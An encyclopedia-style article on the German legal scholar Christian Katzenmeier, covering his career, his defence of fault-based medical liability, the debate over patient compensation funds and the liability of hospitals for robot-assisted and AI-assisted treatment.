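# Christian Katzenmeier: Cologne medical law professor and scholar of medical liability

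## Education, Cologne institute, handbook and editorial work

Christian Katzenmeier is a German legal scholar who directs the Institute for Medical Law at the University of Cologne. His main field is medical liability (Arzthaftung), the rules on when a doctor or hospital must pay for harming a patient. He has written a long monograph on it, co-writes the handbook *Arztrecht* on the law of the medical profession, and edits the journal *Medizinrecht* (MedR). More recently, he has also written on who should be liable when an AI system harms a patient.

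Medical AI raises much the same liability questions as doctors' errors. If a program misreads a scan and the patient goes untreated, the patient will probably sue the doctor or hospital that relied on the program. The court will then have to decide whether the defendant treated the patient with proper care, whether a lack of care caused the injury, and who loses if the evidence doesn't settle either question. Katzenmeier had worked on these questions for two decades before the AI articles appeared, which is why German writing on medical AI cites him.

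According to the author's note in his *Arzthaftung* (2002), Katzenmeier studied law at Heidelberg from 1984 to 1990, took a doctorate in 1993 and passed the second state examination, which qualifies candidates for the German bench and bar, in 1994. His book *Vertragliche und deliktische Haftung in ihrem Zusammenspiel* (1994), published by Duncker & Humblot in Berlin, is about how liability in contract and liability in tort (the law of wrongs outside contract) fit together. Its test case is the "weiterfressender Mangel" (literally, a defect that eats its way onward), in which one small faulty part of a valuable purchase later ruins the rest. This can be seen as a bad bargain, which is a matter for contract, or as damage to the buyer's property, which is a matter for tort.

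He returned to the question years later in *Weiterfresser im Spannungsfeld von zivilrechtlicher Dogmatik und Kasuistik*, which sets out the test that Germany's Federal Court of Justice adopted in a case about a car's accelerator cable. By that test, the buyer can rely only on the contract if the loss is the same as the value the thing lacked from the start because of its defect. Injured patients also have two routes to compensation, and much of medical liability law depends on how those routes differ.

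In late summer 1994 Katzenmeier became an assistant at Heidelberg's chair for civil law, German private law and German legal history. His teacher there was Adolf Laufs, a jurist and legal historian who had founded the handbook *Arztrecht* and helped run MedR. From 1997 to 2000 the German Research Foundation funded his work on the habilitation, the second, larger thesis and examination that traditionally qualifies a German scholar for a professorship. The Heidelberg law faculty considered the thesis in the winter of 2000/2001, and Erik Jayme wrote the second report. In 2001 Katzenmeier became a Privatdozent (a scholar entitled to teach but without a chair) for civil law, medical law and civil procedure.

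The thesis was published the next year as *Arzthaftung* (the publisher's English title is *Liability for Medical Malpractice*). It is a defence of personal fault as the basis for doctors' liability. It opens with the changing relation between doctor and patient, then covers the legal bases of liability, insurance, the two main grounds for a claim (a treatment error or a failure to inform the patient) and procedure. By far the longest chapter, at about 120 pages, is on evidence, which often decides these cases. The publisher lists eleven reviews, including some in Austrian, Swiss and Belgian law journals and one in a journal for practising gynaecologists.

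### The Institute for Medical Law

Katzenmeier moved to Cologne in the summer of 2002 to take up a professorship for civil law and civil procedure. He gives the date in *Treuer Gefährte* (Kölner Universitätsmagazin, 2024). The post's title did not mention medical law. By his account, the institute already existed when he moved house from Heidelberg in 2005. It held its ceremonial opening on 24 October 2006.

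One of the guests that day was Rainer Hess, then the impartial chairman of the Federal Joint Committee, the body that decides which treatments Germany's statutory health insurers must cover. Katzenmeier's tribute *Rainer Hess und das Institut für Medizinrecht der Universität zu Köln* (2012) shows that the institute dealt from early on with the people who run the German health system as well as with other professors. Hess moderated the institute's first Kölner Medizinrechtstag (Cologne medical law day) on 1 October 2008, on the image of the doctor in the 21st century. He then proposed the theme of the second, on steering the supply of medicines, which the committee and the institute jointly hosted on 20 November 2009. MedR printed the papers the following April.

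Katzenmeier edits the institute's book series, the *Kölner Schriften zum Medizinrecht*, which Springer publishes and which reached its eleventh volume in 2013. Several volumes began as doctoral theses at the institute. Johannes Arnade (2010) wrote on how limited funds affect the legal standard of care, and Christian Zimmermann (2012) on the rule-making power of the Federal Joint Committee. K. Kubella (2011) drafted a complete set of provisions on the treatment contract for the civil code, two years before parliament enacted its own, and J. Thüß (2012) examined the law on hospitals' internal systems for reporting errors and near misses. Katzenmeier and S. Schrag-Slavu wrote the second volume (2010), on the legal requirements for telemedicine in ambulances.

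Katzenmeier led the May 2024 meeting of the association of German-speaking teachers of medical law in Cologne. The institute's programme for *Arzt – Patient – Gesellschaft* (2024) lists talks on patients' rights, the health service after the pandemic, economic crime in health care and digitalisation, as well as a session on new ways of compensating patients. In that session, Karl Stöger of Vienna described Austria's compensation funds, and Mark Makowsky of Mannheim discussed insurance and fund schemes that would replace or supplement liability. Katzenmeier had already given nearly eighty pages of *Arzthaftung* to insurance and such schemes. The papers made up a special issue of *Medizinrecht* (2024) that September, which opened with an editorial by Katzenmeier.

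At the Bundestag's request, he wrote *Opfer von Behandlungsfehlern stärken und Härtefallfonds einführen* (2020), an expert statement for its health committee on a motion by the Greens to strengthen the position of victims of treatment errors and set up a hardship fund for them.

Katzenmeier still directs the institute. The university introduced him as its director in October 2026, when he answered a reader's question in *How can medical malpractice be avoided?*. He defines malpractice there as a medical procedure that falls short of professional standards at the time of treatment, including misdiagnoses, medication errors and poor after-care as well as surgical errors. He writes that many errors come from badly organised work rather than individual misconduct, and favours a culture that learns from errors over one that assigns blame. This is compatible with his monograph in defence of fault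 because prevention and compensation serve different purposes. A hospital can study a mishap without looking for a culprit, but a court deciding who pays needs a reason to shift the loss from the patient to someone else.

Outside the institute, Katzenmeier is deputy director of ceres, a Cologne centre for the ethics, law, economics and social science of health, and a founding member of a Cologne research centre for the law and ethics of digital transformation, according to a University of Göttingen profile, *Prof. Dr. iur. Christian Katzenmeier*.

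### The handbook *Arztrecht*

Laufs wrote the first five editions of *Arztrecht* alone, the fifth appearing in 1993. Katzenmeier and Volker Lipp joined him as co-authors for the sixth (C.H.Beck, 2009). The publisher announced a complete revision with fuller treatment of cost pressure and liability, quality assurance, and the doctor's freedom to choose a therapy. All three topics have their own headings in Katzenmeier's habilitation, so he probably contributed this material.

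The seventh edition of Laufs, Katzenmeier and Lipp's *Arztrecht* followed in August 2015. Its title page lists Laufs as founder and Katzenmeier and Lipp as continuing the work. This edition had to cover the Patients' Rights Act of 2013, which had added the treatment contract to the civil code. The eighth edition, Laufs, Katzenmeier and Lipp's *Arztrecht* (2021), is dated 2021 but went on sale in November 2020. The ninth, Katzenmeier and Lipp's *Arztrecht* (2026), was published on 18 June 2026 and no longer lists Laufs as an author. The book has grown from 531 pages in 2009 to 678.

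It covers a doctor's working life from the legal side:

- the rules of the profession, the treatment contract and the duty to help
- informing patients and obtaining their consent
- abortion, reproductive medicine and genetics
- confidentiality and record-keeping
- errors and liability, including whom to sue and who must prove what
- the doctor as expert witness
- autopsies, transplants, intensive care and research on human subjects

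C.H.Beck sells the handbook to attorneys, judges and doctors in a series for legal practice, so it has to make the law clear to physicians and still be useful to specialist attorneys. Dieter Hart, a medical lawyer at Bremen, praised the seventh edition as exemplary in method and precise in doctrine, though the source for this praise is the publisher's own advertisement.

Readers can confuse the handbook's chapter on liability, "Arztfehler und Haftpflicht" (medical error and liability), with Katzenmeier's habilitation, a separate book titled *Arzthaftung*.

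### The journal, the commentary and a prize

The journal *Medizinrecht* (MedR) has appeared since 1983, at first every two months and monthly since 1993, according to the library catalogue RelBib. Katzenmeier was one of its two editors in charge by July 2009. That month, Katzenmeier and Dahm (2009) signed an editorial for the 75th birthday of Hans-Jürgen Rieger, an attorney who had run the journal with Laufs from 1991 and was now handing over. Springer's flyer for the journal names Katzenmeier and the attorney Martin Stellpflug as editors. The subjects it lists include treatment, liability, health insurance, the contracts of doctors who treat publicly insured patients, and medical criminal law.

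The March 2026 issue of *Medizinrecht*, for example, runs to 110 pages. It has six articles, on subjects such as liability in drug trials, living organ donation and foreign medical diplomas, followed by a section of court decisions. The first decision is the Federal Constitutional Court's ruling of September 2025 on triage, which Helmut Frister also discusses in one of the articles. According to the journal's notes for authors, the editors also prepare or revise some of the court decisions and their headnotes, the one or two sentences at the top that state the rule. Headnotes matter because busy lawyers often read little else of a judgment.

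Katzenmeier's other large editorial job is C.F. Müller's *Heidelberger Kommentar Arztrecht Krankenhausrecht Medizinrecht* (HK-AKM), which he edits with three practising attorneys, Franz-Josef Dahm, Stellpflug and Ole Ziegler. It grew out of a dictionary of medical law that Rieger published in 1984. Katzenmeier and Dahm noted that it had passed 4,000 pages by 2009; it has since reached about 7,800, in five binders and online. Its more than 300 articles are arranged alphabetically, from billing fraud to second opinions. The work is loose-leaf, so subscribers replace pages as the law changes.

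Katzenmeier received the Hans Kelsen Prize in 2022, according to the university's *Award for Prof. Dr Zimmermann from the WiSo Faculty* (2022). The prize provides 60,000 euros a year for two years. Cologne awards it to its own researchers in law and economics, according to the university's *Research Prizes for six outstanding researchers* (2025), so it is evidence of his standing within the university more than outside it.

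### German liability law, shown on one operation

A hospital surgeon cuts through a patient's bile duct while removing the gallbladder. The patient needs a second operation and misses three months of work. Whether anyone must pay depends mainly on the German Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, BGB).

The patient's first route is a claim in contract. The contract is ordinarily with the hospital rather than the surgeon, and sections 630a to 630h, in the code's title on service contracts, govern it. The hospital owes treatment that meets the generally accepted professional standards of the time, but not a cure. If the treatment falls short, § 280 gives the patient damages for breach of duty. Under § 278, the surgeon is the hospital's contractual assistant (Erfüllungsgehilfe), so the surgeon's fault counts as the hospital's own, even if the hospital chose an excellent surgeon.

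Tort is the second route, and it needs no contract. Under § 823, anyone who unlawfully injures another person's body or health, on purpose or through carelessness, must pay for the harm. The patient can bring this claim against the surgeon personally. The hospital can be liable too, because § 831 treats the surgeon as its assistant in tort (Verrichtungsgehilfe), but it can avoid liability by proving that it took proper care in choosing and supervising the surgeon, or that the harm would have happened anyway (exculpation). The patient may rely on both contract and tort but can collect only once. Until August 2002, generally only tort gave compensation for pain and suffering. Katzenmeier finished *Arzthaftung* while the bill that changed this was still pending.

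On either route, the patient normally gets nothing without fault. Under this fault principle, a person pays for harm only if they caused it intentionally or carelessly. Carelessness, in § 276, means failing to take the care that the situation requires, and courts judge it by an objective standard. With the help of a medical expert, they compare what the surgeon did with what a careful surgeon in the same field would have done, so tiredness or thin training is no excuse. If inflammation had distorted the patient's anatomy so badly that a careful surgeon would have made the same cut, nobody was at fault and the patient has no claim for the error. The patient might still have a claim if nobody had warned them that the operation could injure the bile duct, because their consent may then be invalid and the hospital may have to pay even for flawless surgery.

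Strict liability (Gefährdungshaftung) would change the result in the case of the inflamed tissue. It makes whoever runs a special source of danger pay for the harm that results, even if they acted lawfully and carefully. German law applies it to the keeper of a car but not to a surgeon. Under product liability, the maker of a surgical clip that failed because of a manufacturing flaw may also have to pay without having been careless, but only because the clip was defective. Katzenmeier therefore distinguishes liability for defects without fault from strict liability, though many writers treat them as the same.

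That leaves the burden of proof, the rule on who loses when a disputed fact cannot be established. In principle the patient must prove both the error and that it caused the injury. Say the surgeon was careless, but the patient's bile duct was already scarred, and no expert can tell whether the later narrowing came from the cut or from the old disease. The patient loses. German courts found this too harsh in some situations and developed exceptions, which parliament wrote into § 630h in 2013:

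| What happened in the operation | What the court then presumes, unless the hospital or surgeon disproves it |
|---|---|
| The surgeon made a gross error of a kind that can cause such an injury | The error caused the injury |
| The records do not mention an essential step, such as identifying the duct before cutting | The surgeon left the step out |
| A trainee not yet fit for the operation carried it out | The lack of skill caused the injury |
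| The harm came from a risk the hospital could fully control, such as a faulty electrical instrument | There was a treatment error |

The evidence chapter of *Arzthaftung*, published eleven years before the statute, has headings for all four situations. Under the last, fully controllable risks, Katzenmeier included a separate subsection on the use of medical equipment.

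## Fault as the ground of medical liability

*Arzthaftung* opens with the claim that liability law is eroding. Katzenmeier saw courts widening liability while it mattered less and less, because social insurance already paid for most of the harm. He described a shift from an older view, in which people compensate those they have wronged, to a newer one, in which the community shares the cost of misfortune and who did what hardly matters. Some reformers wanted to complete this shift in medicine by having the community bear the whole risk of treatment.

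Katzenmeier treats medical harm as a matter between two people, which private law should settle on the basis of freedom and personal responsibility. He concedes in the preface that strengthening patients' position while defending doctors' freedom may seem impossible, but he thinks the fault principle can do both.

### How fault is meant to serve doctor and patient

Katzenmeier's argument starts with a patient in need, who entrusts life and health to a doctor with far more knowledge of both. Legal rules can reduce this inequality, he writes, but never remove it, so treatment depends on trust. The doctor also needs some discretion to decide, often without certainty, what suits the particular patient. In return, the doctor owes the patient careful treatment and honest information.

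Fault-based liability suits the doctor-patient relationship for two reasons. A doctor who took proper care owes no damages, however badly the treatment ended, and can therefore attempt a risky operation when it offers the patient the best chance. Doctors also have a reason to be careful, because they must pay if they are careless. In *Ersetzung der Arzthaftung durch Versicherungsschutz*, an essay dedicated to his teacher Laufs in 1995, Katzenmeier borrowed the word "Gewissenswecker" (an alarm clock for the conscience) to describe this second effect.

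All this presupposes that doctors can meet their duties. If a court demands more than any careful doctor could do, it in effect imposes strict liability, even if it still speaks of fault. In the book, Katzenmeier traces how courts weakened the fault principle by setting ever stricter duties and relieving patients of more and more of the burden of proof.

He also rejects open strict liability for doctors. The danger usually comes from the patient's existing illness, not from the doctor. Katzenmeier (2020) told the Bundestag that harm that appears after treatment can come from the illness as easily as from an error. A doctor who also had to pay for harm caused by the illness would be liable for mere chance.

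Strict liability might also change how doctors work. In a 2009 column for the Rheinisches Ärzteblatt, Katzenmeier described doctors who fear lawsuits and either do too little, because they are afraid to act, or order needless tests to protect themselves. He was writing about too much law in general, and he warned against dramatising the problem. Under strict liability, this defensive medicine would probably take a different form. Extra tests would no longer protect doctors who have to pay even for flawless work, but turning away high-risk patients would.

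### Insurance in place of liability

The more serious alternative to fault is insurance. According to Katzenmeier's essay, liability insurers in the mid-1990s received more than 10,000 new claims against doctors a year, and about 1,000 cases went to court. Judges dismissed around half of the court cases and awarded damages in a tenth, and the parties settled the rest. Reformers concluded that patients needed another way to get compensation.

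They proposed "patient insurance", which would pay patients directly for injuries from treatment, whether or not anyone was careless. The liability insurance that doctors already carry pays only if the doctor is liable. Doctors and hospitals would have to buy patient insurance for their patients, and it would top up what social insurance already pays.

In the book, Katzenmeier examines three foreign or former models:

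- **Sweden** introduced a private insurance scheme in 1975, paid for by the regional authorities that ran nearly all health care. Patients can still sue, but they rarely do because a claim on the insurance is easier.
- **New Zealand** covers "medical misadventure" under a public accident insurance scheme, and the statute bars lawsuits wherever the scheme applies.
- **East Germany** added state support for people harmed by medical measures to its ordinary liability law. Katzenmeier later traced this support to the citizen's duty to stay healthy for the socialist state, and judged that its procedure fell short of the rule of law. This is more an objection to the state that ran the scheme than to compensation without fault.

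Sweden provides the best case for replacing liability. As Katzenmeier himself reports, doctors there no longer feared an inquiry into what had gone wrong, and many helped their patients file claims. Insurers paid generously, although people had expected them to contest everything. Patients didn't have to prove carelessness, and both sides avoided long and costly trials. Supporters also hoped to end a bad habit of German litigation, in which patients who can't prove an error allege instead that nobody informed them properly.

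These benefits depend on releasing the doctor from liability. Hans-Leo Weyers, who wrote an expert opinion for the German Jurists' Conference of 1978, saw that an insurer should not be able to reclaim its money from a careless doctor. Otherwise the dispute over fault would move to a second trial, and doctors would stop cooperating. Katzenmeier accepts this reasoning, and it leads to his main objection, that a doctor who never has to answer for carelessness loses a reason to avoid it.

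He tests the idea on six points in the book, and the earlier essay contains much of the reasoning.

An insurer that doesn't pay for illness must distinguish harm caused by treatment from the natural course of the disease. The Swedish insurance terms took fifteen complicated paragraphs to do this. Patients would still have to argue about causation, though no longer about fault. Katzenmeier's case did not depend on this point, however.

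Social insurance covers medical costs and much of a patient's lost income but pays nothing for pain and suffering, so this is one of the losses for which patients still need a claim. A new scheme would have to either pay for pain and suffering, at considerable expense, or give some patients less than they could win in court.

Katzenmeier gives prevention about ten pages in the book, far more than any of his other points. He admits that liability insurance greatly weakens the deterrent, since careless doctors seldom pay in person. But insurers can raise premiums after a claim or leave part of the loss with the doctor, and nobody likes to appear in court as a defendant. Judges also spell out doctors' duties case by case, and their rulings can help doctors press a cost-conscious hospital administration for better conditions. If civil liability were abolished, he expects that disciplinary or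 criminal penalties would have to replace it, which would frighten doctors more.

Relying on the Austrian jurist Helmut Koziol, Katzenmeier questions why a person injured without fault in hospital should receive more than one injured without fault at home. People normally bear their own losses unless there is a reason to shift them to someone else, such as that person's fault or use of a dangerous thing for their own benefit.

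Katzenmeier expected high administrative costs and generous payments that nobody would have a reason to resist. The patient wants the money, the doctor sympathises with the patient, and the insurer can pass the expense on through higher premiums.

The last point is that doctors claim independence in their work and, in return, must answer for harm. This is a reason to make careless doctors pay, but it doesn't show that a patient injured without anyone's fault should receive no compensation.

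The argument about special treatment seems the strongest, because it deals with that patient directly and doesn't depend on a forecast. Katzenmeier acknowledged that nobody had the data to estimate the cost of a German scheme, and his argument about prevention relies on plausibility rather than measured error rates. But the argument about special treatment applies mainly to schemes confined to medicine. New Zealand insures people against accidents generally, so the comparison with other accident victims largely doesn't apply there. A different comparison, which Katzenmeier takes from the medical lawyer Erwin Deutsch, does apply, because an illness that runs its course can burden a patient as heavily as an accident.

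### Proof and the risks a hospital controls

If fault remains the ground of liability, patients need a fair chance of proving it. Katzenmeier therefore looks largely to the rules of evidence to protect them. The aim is "equality of arms" in court between a patient who may have been under anaesthetic and a hospital whose staff know what they did.

Katzenmeier sets out both the criticism of the courts' rule on gross errors and the possible justifications for the rule. Courts at that time granted the patient relief "up to and including" a reversal of the burden of proof, a formula that left the exact consequence uncertain. In discussing missing records, he considers tests that were never carried out as well as steps that were never written down. If a doctor fails to order an obvious scan, no expert can say later what it would have shown, and the doctor has caused this gap in the evidence.

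The courts also developed the presumption for fully controllable risks. Patients normally have to prove an error because the human body is unpredictable and a bad result can occur without one. That reason does not apply when the harm comes from a broken machine or confusion over who was in charge. The hospital chose the equipment, maintains it and organises the work, and the patient's illness has nothing to do with the failure. In the book, Katzenmeier lists medical equipment first in this group, then organisation and coordination, and then operations by beginners. His heading does not specify whether a court presumes fault or an error. In 2013, Parliament enacted a presumption of error and gave beginners a separate rule.

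These rules create some tension within the defence of fault. Each presumption helps a patient whom the doctor has wronged, but it can also make a careful doctor pay damages when the evidence is inconclusive. Katzenmeier accepts presumptions for particular situations but resists a general lowering of the standard of proof. That question takes up about the last thirty pages of the evidence chapter and has since become the main point of dispute.

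### The Patients' Rights Act and the idea of a fund

The Patients' Rights Act of 2013 changed less than its name suggests, because it kept fault as the basis of liability and took its main rules on proof from the courts. Katzenmeier gave one of the two lectures on the subject printed in *Karlsruher Forum 2013*. By his account, parliament wanted to make patients' rights clear, reliable and balanced, and to ensure that patients could enforce them in practice.

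During the debate on the Act, some of the German states asked for a compensation fund. The federal government declined because it doubted that a fund would fit a system of individual liability and questioned who would pay for it. Dieter Hart, who had reviewed *Arzthaftung* in 2003, and Robert Francke then drafted a detailed model of such a fund for the city of Hamburg in August 2013.

Ten years later, Hart defended the model in *Patientenentschädigungs-/Härtefallfonds*. He begins with patients who can show that a doctor probably harmed them but can't prove it to the standard a court requires. Unless the error was gross, they usually get nothing. Hart sums this up pointedly by saying that doctors are not liable for simple negligence. He also criticises the courts for treating many wrong diagnoses as excusable and not holding hospitals strictly enough to precautions such as surgical checklists.

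His fund would supplement liability without replacing it. It would pay for serious injuries suffered in hospital if treatment probably caused them and an error was probably involved. A wider version would also cover unknown complications. Payments would be capped at €100,000 or €200,000 and include nothing for pain. Patients with a good claim against the hospital would have to pursue it first. The federal government would finance the fund as a temporary trial, and researchers would study the results.

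This proposal avoids Katzenmeier's main objection to patient insurance. According to Hart, Katzenmeier wrote in the journal *Versicherungsrecht* in 2014 that such a fund would neither clash with the legal system nor weaken prevention. He confirmed this view in 2020 and added that a fund could help protect the fault principle. Judges who pity a badly injured patient are tempted to invent duties or stretch the idea of fault, and a fund could reduce that temptation.

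His remaining doubts are about justification and money. Germany compensates some groups from public funds, including people harmed by thalidomide and victims of crime. He sees a special responsibility of the community in such cases, for example because the state itself had failed. He argues that a patient who chooses treatment for their own benefit has no comparable claim on taxpayers. Making private insurers or hospitals contribute would raise constitutional problems. Injured patients might also accept a quick, small payment and give up a larger claim.

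Hart answers that statutory health insurance already bears the risks of treatment, including the cost of treating its unwanted consequences, and that the rest of health law should do the same, at least in part. He also cites Austria, where hospital patients pay €0.73 a day, for at most 28 days a year, into funds for cases in which liability is unclear. Memmer's *Modelle einer Entschädigung nach Behandlungsfehlern* credits Austria's out-of-court bodies, including these funds, with helping patients quickly and without the risk of legal costs. The liability scholar Gerhard Wagner objects that patients there turn to the fund instead of suing, so the public pays for hospitals' mistakes. Hart replies that his model would first check whether the hospital is liable.

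Both sides have a point, but Hart's proposal for a trial run is hard to dismiss. Much of the disagreement is about how many patients would apply, what their claims would cost and whether they would stop suing. A limited trial run could answer these questions, though it could not settle whether taxpayers owe these patients more than they owe other people who suffer bad luck.

Hart reports that Katzenmeier thought it worth discussing a cap on doctors' liability, with a fund to pay the part of very large losses above the cap. This would help keep doctors insurable, whereas Hart's fund is for patients who can't prove their case.

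### The dispute in 2026

Germany still has no general fund for injured patients. The governing parties promised one in their 2021 coalition agreement, and in 2024, according to the Ärztekammer Nordrhein, health minister Karl Lauterbach was still promising to clearly strengthen patients' rights. In August 2026, patient advocates again called a fund overdue in the press release *Patientenschützer fordern Zentralregister für Behandlungsfehler* (2026).

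Parliament has meanwhile turned to the question of proof. In January 2026, Heitmann, Dahmen and other Green members called for a reform of the 2013 Act in their motion *Eine Reform des Patientenrechtegesetzes ist überfällig* (2026). The health committee held a hearing on 25 March. The AOK-Bundesverband, which represents a large group of statutory health insurers, welcomed the motion in *AOK zum Grünen-Vorstoß* (2026). These insurers can themselves recover treatment costs from a liable doctor.

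In his statement, Katzenmeier (2026) opposed what he considered the motion's central demand, that a patient should win if the error more likely than not caused the injury. At present, a judge must be convinced that it did, with a certainty that leaves no reasonable doubt.

Suppose the patient with the damaged bile duct has lost €100,000, and an expert puts the chance that the surgeon's error caused the loss at 60 per cent. Under the present rule the patient normally receives nothing unless the error was gross, whereas the proposal would award the full €100,000. Katzenmeier thinks it unreasonable to make a doctor pay everything on a 60 per cent probability, and says that consistent reformers would have to award €60,000. He rejects this too, because he thinks a doctor who only possibly caused the harm should owe nothing and a patient who has proved the case should receive everything. Since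 some doubt nearly always remains, proportional awards would leave almost every patient with less than full compensation.

He also doubts that experts can give such percentages honestly when the difference between 49.9 and 50.1 would decide the case. His deepest objection returns to the preface of 2001. In his view, a doctor who pays for having probably caused an injury is paying for exposing the patient to a risk, and liability for wrongs becomes compensation for misfortune. This objection isn't decisive, because the patient would still have to prove a treatment error, so the doctor would have done something wrong, and English courts decide such cases on the balance of probabilities without having given up fault. His more practical worry is that a further rise in insurance premiums could endanger the supply of obstetric care.

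The Greens followed their motion in July with a bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Patientenrechtegesetzes* (2026). Among other things, they want binding standards for medical experts' reports, on which most of these cases depend. Katzenmeier is closer to them on this point. In 2020 he told the Bundestag that medical experts need special training so that loyalty to their profession doesn't bias their judgement.

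## From surgical robots to AI: the liability of doctors and hospitals

In September 1995 a surgeon gave a patient an artificial hip, using a computer-assisted milling system called Robodoc. The operation took five and a half hours. The prosthesis fitted exactly, but the operation damaged a nerve, and the patient has had trouble with her leg and foot ever since. She sued the clinic, its medical director and the surgeon. Eleven years later Katzenmeier wrote a note on the case, discussing how the law should treat new machines in medicine.

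### The "Robodoc" ruling

In its judgment of 13 June 2006 (*Urteil VI ZR 323/04*), the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH) first considered whether the clinic should have used the robot at all. Doctors may use a new method only if a responsible comparison with the standard treatment, including both foreseeable and suspected drawbacks, justifies it. The appeal court had found that Robodoc was no worse than operating by hand and that the clinic's team had special training. A medical expert had also explained that a surgeon cannot always avoid overstretching the nerve in the narrow space around the hip socket. The BGH therefore found no treatment error.

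The BGH was stricter about what the clinic had told the patient. In standard treatment, a doctor needn't mention that unknown complications are always possible, because this would only confuse and worry people. But Robodoc had its first clinical trial in the United States in 1992, and the clinic had used it only since 1994. The court held that when a method is that new, the doctor must say unmistakably that it may carry unknown risks, so that the patient can choose between familiar dangers and the promised advantages of a less well understood method. The clinic had told the patient that the method was new but had not given this warning.

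She still lost, because her doctors had explained the risk of nerve damage in detail, though in connection with the conventional operation, and she had agreed to go ahead. A patient who knowingly accepts a risk can't claim damages when it occurs just because the doctor failed to mention other risks that didn't occur.

The judges cited *Arzthaftung* twice, once on the duty to explain alternative treatments and once on the duty to mention unknown risks. Katzenmeier's note on the ruling, "Aufklärung über neue medizinische Behandlungsmethoden – 'Robodoc'" ("Informing patients about new medical treatment methods"), appeared the same year in the Neue Juristische Wochenschrift (NJW), a general law weekly. Buchner (2006) asked a wider question in the subtitle of *Der Einsatz neuer medizinischer Behandlungsmethoden*, whether new methods call for information from the doctor or preventive control. The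 question is fair because a warning lets a patient refuse a robot but doesn't make the robot any safer.

### From automation to autonomy

Katzenmeier's survey of the field, "Big Data, E-Health, M-Health, KI und Robotik in der Medizin", opened the April 2019 issue of Medizinrecht. His narrower article, "KI in der Medizin – Haftungsfragen" (AI in medicine: questions of liability), opened the October 2021 issue. His *Haftungsrechtliche Rahmenbedingungen der Digitalisierung des Gesundheitswesens* (2024), an open-access book chapter, is a shortened and updated version of the 2021 article and refers readers to the original for more on evidence and insurance. Lawyers still use the 2021 article. Ritter (2025), for example, quoted its definition of AI in *KI im Krankenhaus*, a webinar for Berlin's hospital association, as self-learning software that makes complex selections from large amounts of data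 and carries them out through machines.

Robodoc was not AI in this sense. Eichelberger (2024), in *Rechtliche Aspekte des Einsatzes von KI bei der medizinischen Behandlung*, uses it as his example of an automated system, which carries out steps a doctor has set in advance, whereas an autonomous system takes steps that nobody has set. Katzenmeier classes the Da Vinci surgical robot as automated too, and contrasts it with STAR, an experimental robot that performed a keyhole operation without human help in 2022. By "autonomy" he means only this technical independence, not free will.

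Katzenmeier rejects the view, which he says still prevails, that an autonomous system is just a tool in the user's hand. If it were, a hospital could be liable for it much as it is for a scalpel. He wants lawyers to judge what the system did in the situation in which it made its decision, without simply equating it with a human being. He concedes that in medicine a human still nearly always performs the action the AI recommends, so the AI rarely harms anyone directly the way a self-driving car might.

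### A missed tumour

A hospital buys a system that analyses chest scans. The system misses a patient's small tumour, and the radiologist relies on the result and sends the patient home. By the time another doctor finds the tumour, it has spread. The patient sues the hospital. Germany has no special liability rules for medical AI, so the court must apply the general rules of the Civil Code.

If a careful radiologist would have checked the scan and seen the tumour, this is an ordinary treatment error, and the hospital is liable for its radiologist's mistake. The case is difficult only if the radiologist was entitled to rely on the system, and it is uncertain how often that will be so. Eichelberger compares two family doctors who are unsure about a patch of skin. One sends the patient to a dermatologist, who carelessly overlooks a cancer. The family doctor isn't liable, because he could trust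 the specialist's finding unless it was obviously wrong. The other uses an app designed to detect skin cancer, and the app is wrong. This doctor doesn't have the same protection, because the diagnosis is now part of the doctor's own treatment. A cautious lawyer would therefore recommend the dermatologist even if the app were better at finding cancers. Eichelberger thinks that giving certified systems some of the legal standing of a doctor might solve this problem, but he considers it a matter for the future.

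Ritter reports that the German Medical Assembly resolved in May 2025 that AI may assist decisions but not make them, and that doctors must keep final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment. Ritter advises hospitals to organise their work accordingly. The resolution isn't a liability rule, but if courts take it as a guide to proper care, a radiologist who merely accepts the system's result will more often be at fault. The patient would then have a claim without the need for a new theory of liability for machines.

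For the rest of the example, the radiologist had no reason to doubt the result, and a careful colleague would also have accepted it.

### What the hospital owes the patient

The hospital might have been careless in buying or running the system. Katzenmeier lists demanding duties for medical equipment. The equipment must match the state of medical knowledge, and qualified staff must maintain it regularly. Users must train on it, follow the instructions exactly and keep checking that it works. He thinks these duties become considerably stricter for AI because it is unpredictable. The hospital would be liable for its own breach of duty if it ignored reports that the system overlooked small tumours, or skipped an update meant to fix this. The result is the same in contract and tort, since the duties largely coincide.

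According to Ritter, a hospital that buys an image-analysis system for its doctors is the system's "Betreiber" (deployer) under the EU's AI Act, while the doctor who feeds in the scan is only a user. Deployers of high-risk systems must make sure that staff follow the instructions for use, and must put suitable people in charge of oversight. If a hospital fails to do either, a patient's lawyer could probably cite that as evidence of carelessness.

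These duties do not amount to a guarantee. Katzenmeier repeats the medical lawyer Dieter Giesen's remark that a doctor is no technician in a white coat. If the hospital met all its duties, using the system was not in itself a breach, even though everyone knew that the system could make unforeseeable mistakes. By Katzenmeier's account, Herbert Zech's expert report for the German Jurists' Conference, *Entscheidungen digitaler autonomer Systeme* (2020), instead treats the system's autonomy as the reason for holding its user liable. Katzenmeier replies that this is incompatible with the fault principle, because a user who could not have recognised the error has not been careless. This is convincing as a statement of current law, but it doesn't settle whether parliament should change the law, a question Katzenmeier addresses in his own proposal.

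Katzenmeier writes that hospitals may also have to justify not using AI if an available system is safer than human work, a point he had already made in the 2019 survey. Eichelberger shows that this duty is limited in practice. While AI is a new method, doctors may use it but don't have to. Once it is standard, they must do what is possible and reasonable in their situation, which does not mean buying every new device. However, they may have to tell the patient that better treatment is available elsewhere.

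### What the patient must know

The "Robodoc" rule carries over to AI. Katzenmeier says that as long as the use of AI is a new method, the doctor must tell the patient so and mention that it may involve unknown risks. The doctor can't leave this conversation to an AI system, even to save time, because § 630e of the code requires a person with suitable training to hold it.

A hospital can't avoid the duty because its system has the CE mark, which products need for sale in the EU. According to *Haftung bei Neulandmethode* (2022), a comment on a later BGH ruling about a plastic artificial spinal disc, a method can count as new despite certification, but not every change of material makes it new. For image analysis, a court would therefore have to consider how established the system's use was and how well doctors knew its risks.

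Katzenmeier leaves open whether doctors must still mention the remaining risk from the system's autonomy once AI becomes routine, but would require it where the risk matters to the patient's decision. Eichelberger goes further and advises doctors to disclose the use of AI for now, even if it adds no risk. He bases this on the profession's rules on remote treatment, which require doctors to explain what is special about it. He also doubts that a hospital could defend itself by saying that the patient would have agreed anyway. Many people fear treatment by an autonomous machine, so a patient could plausibly say that the decision would have been hard.

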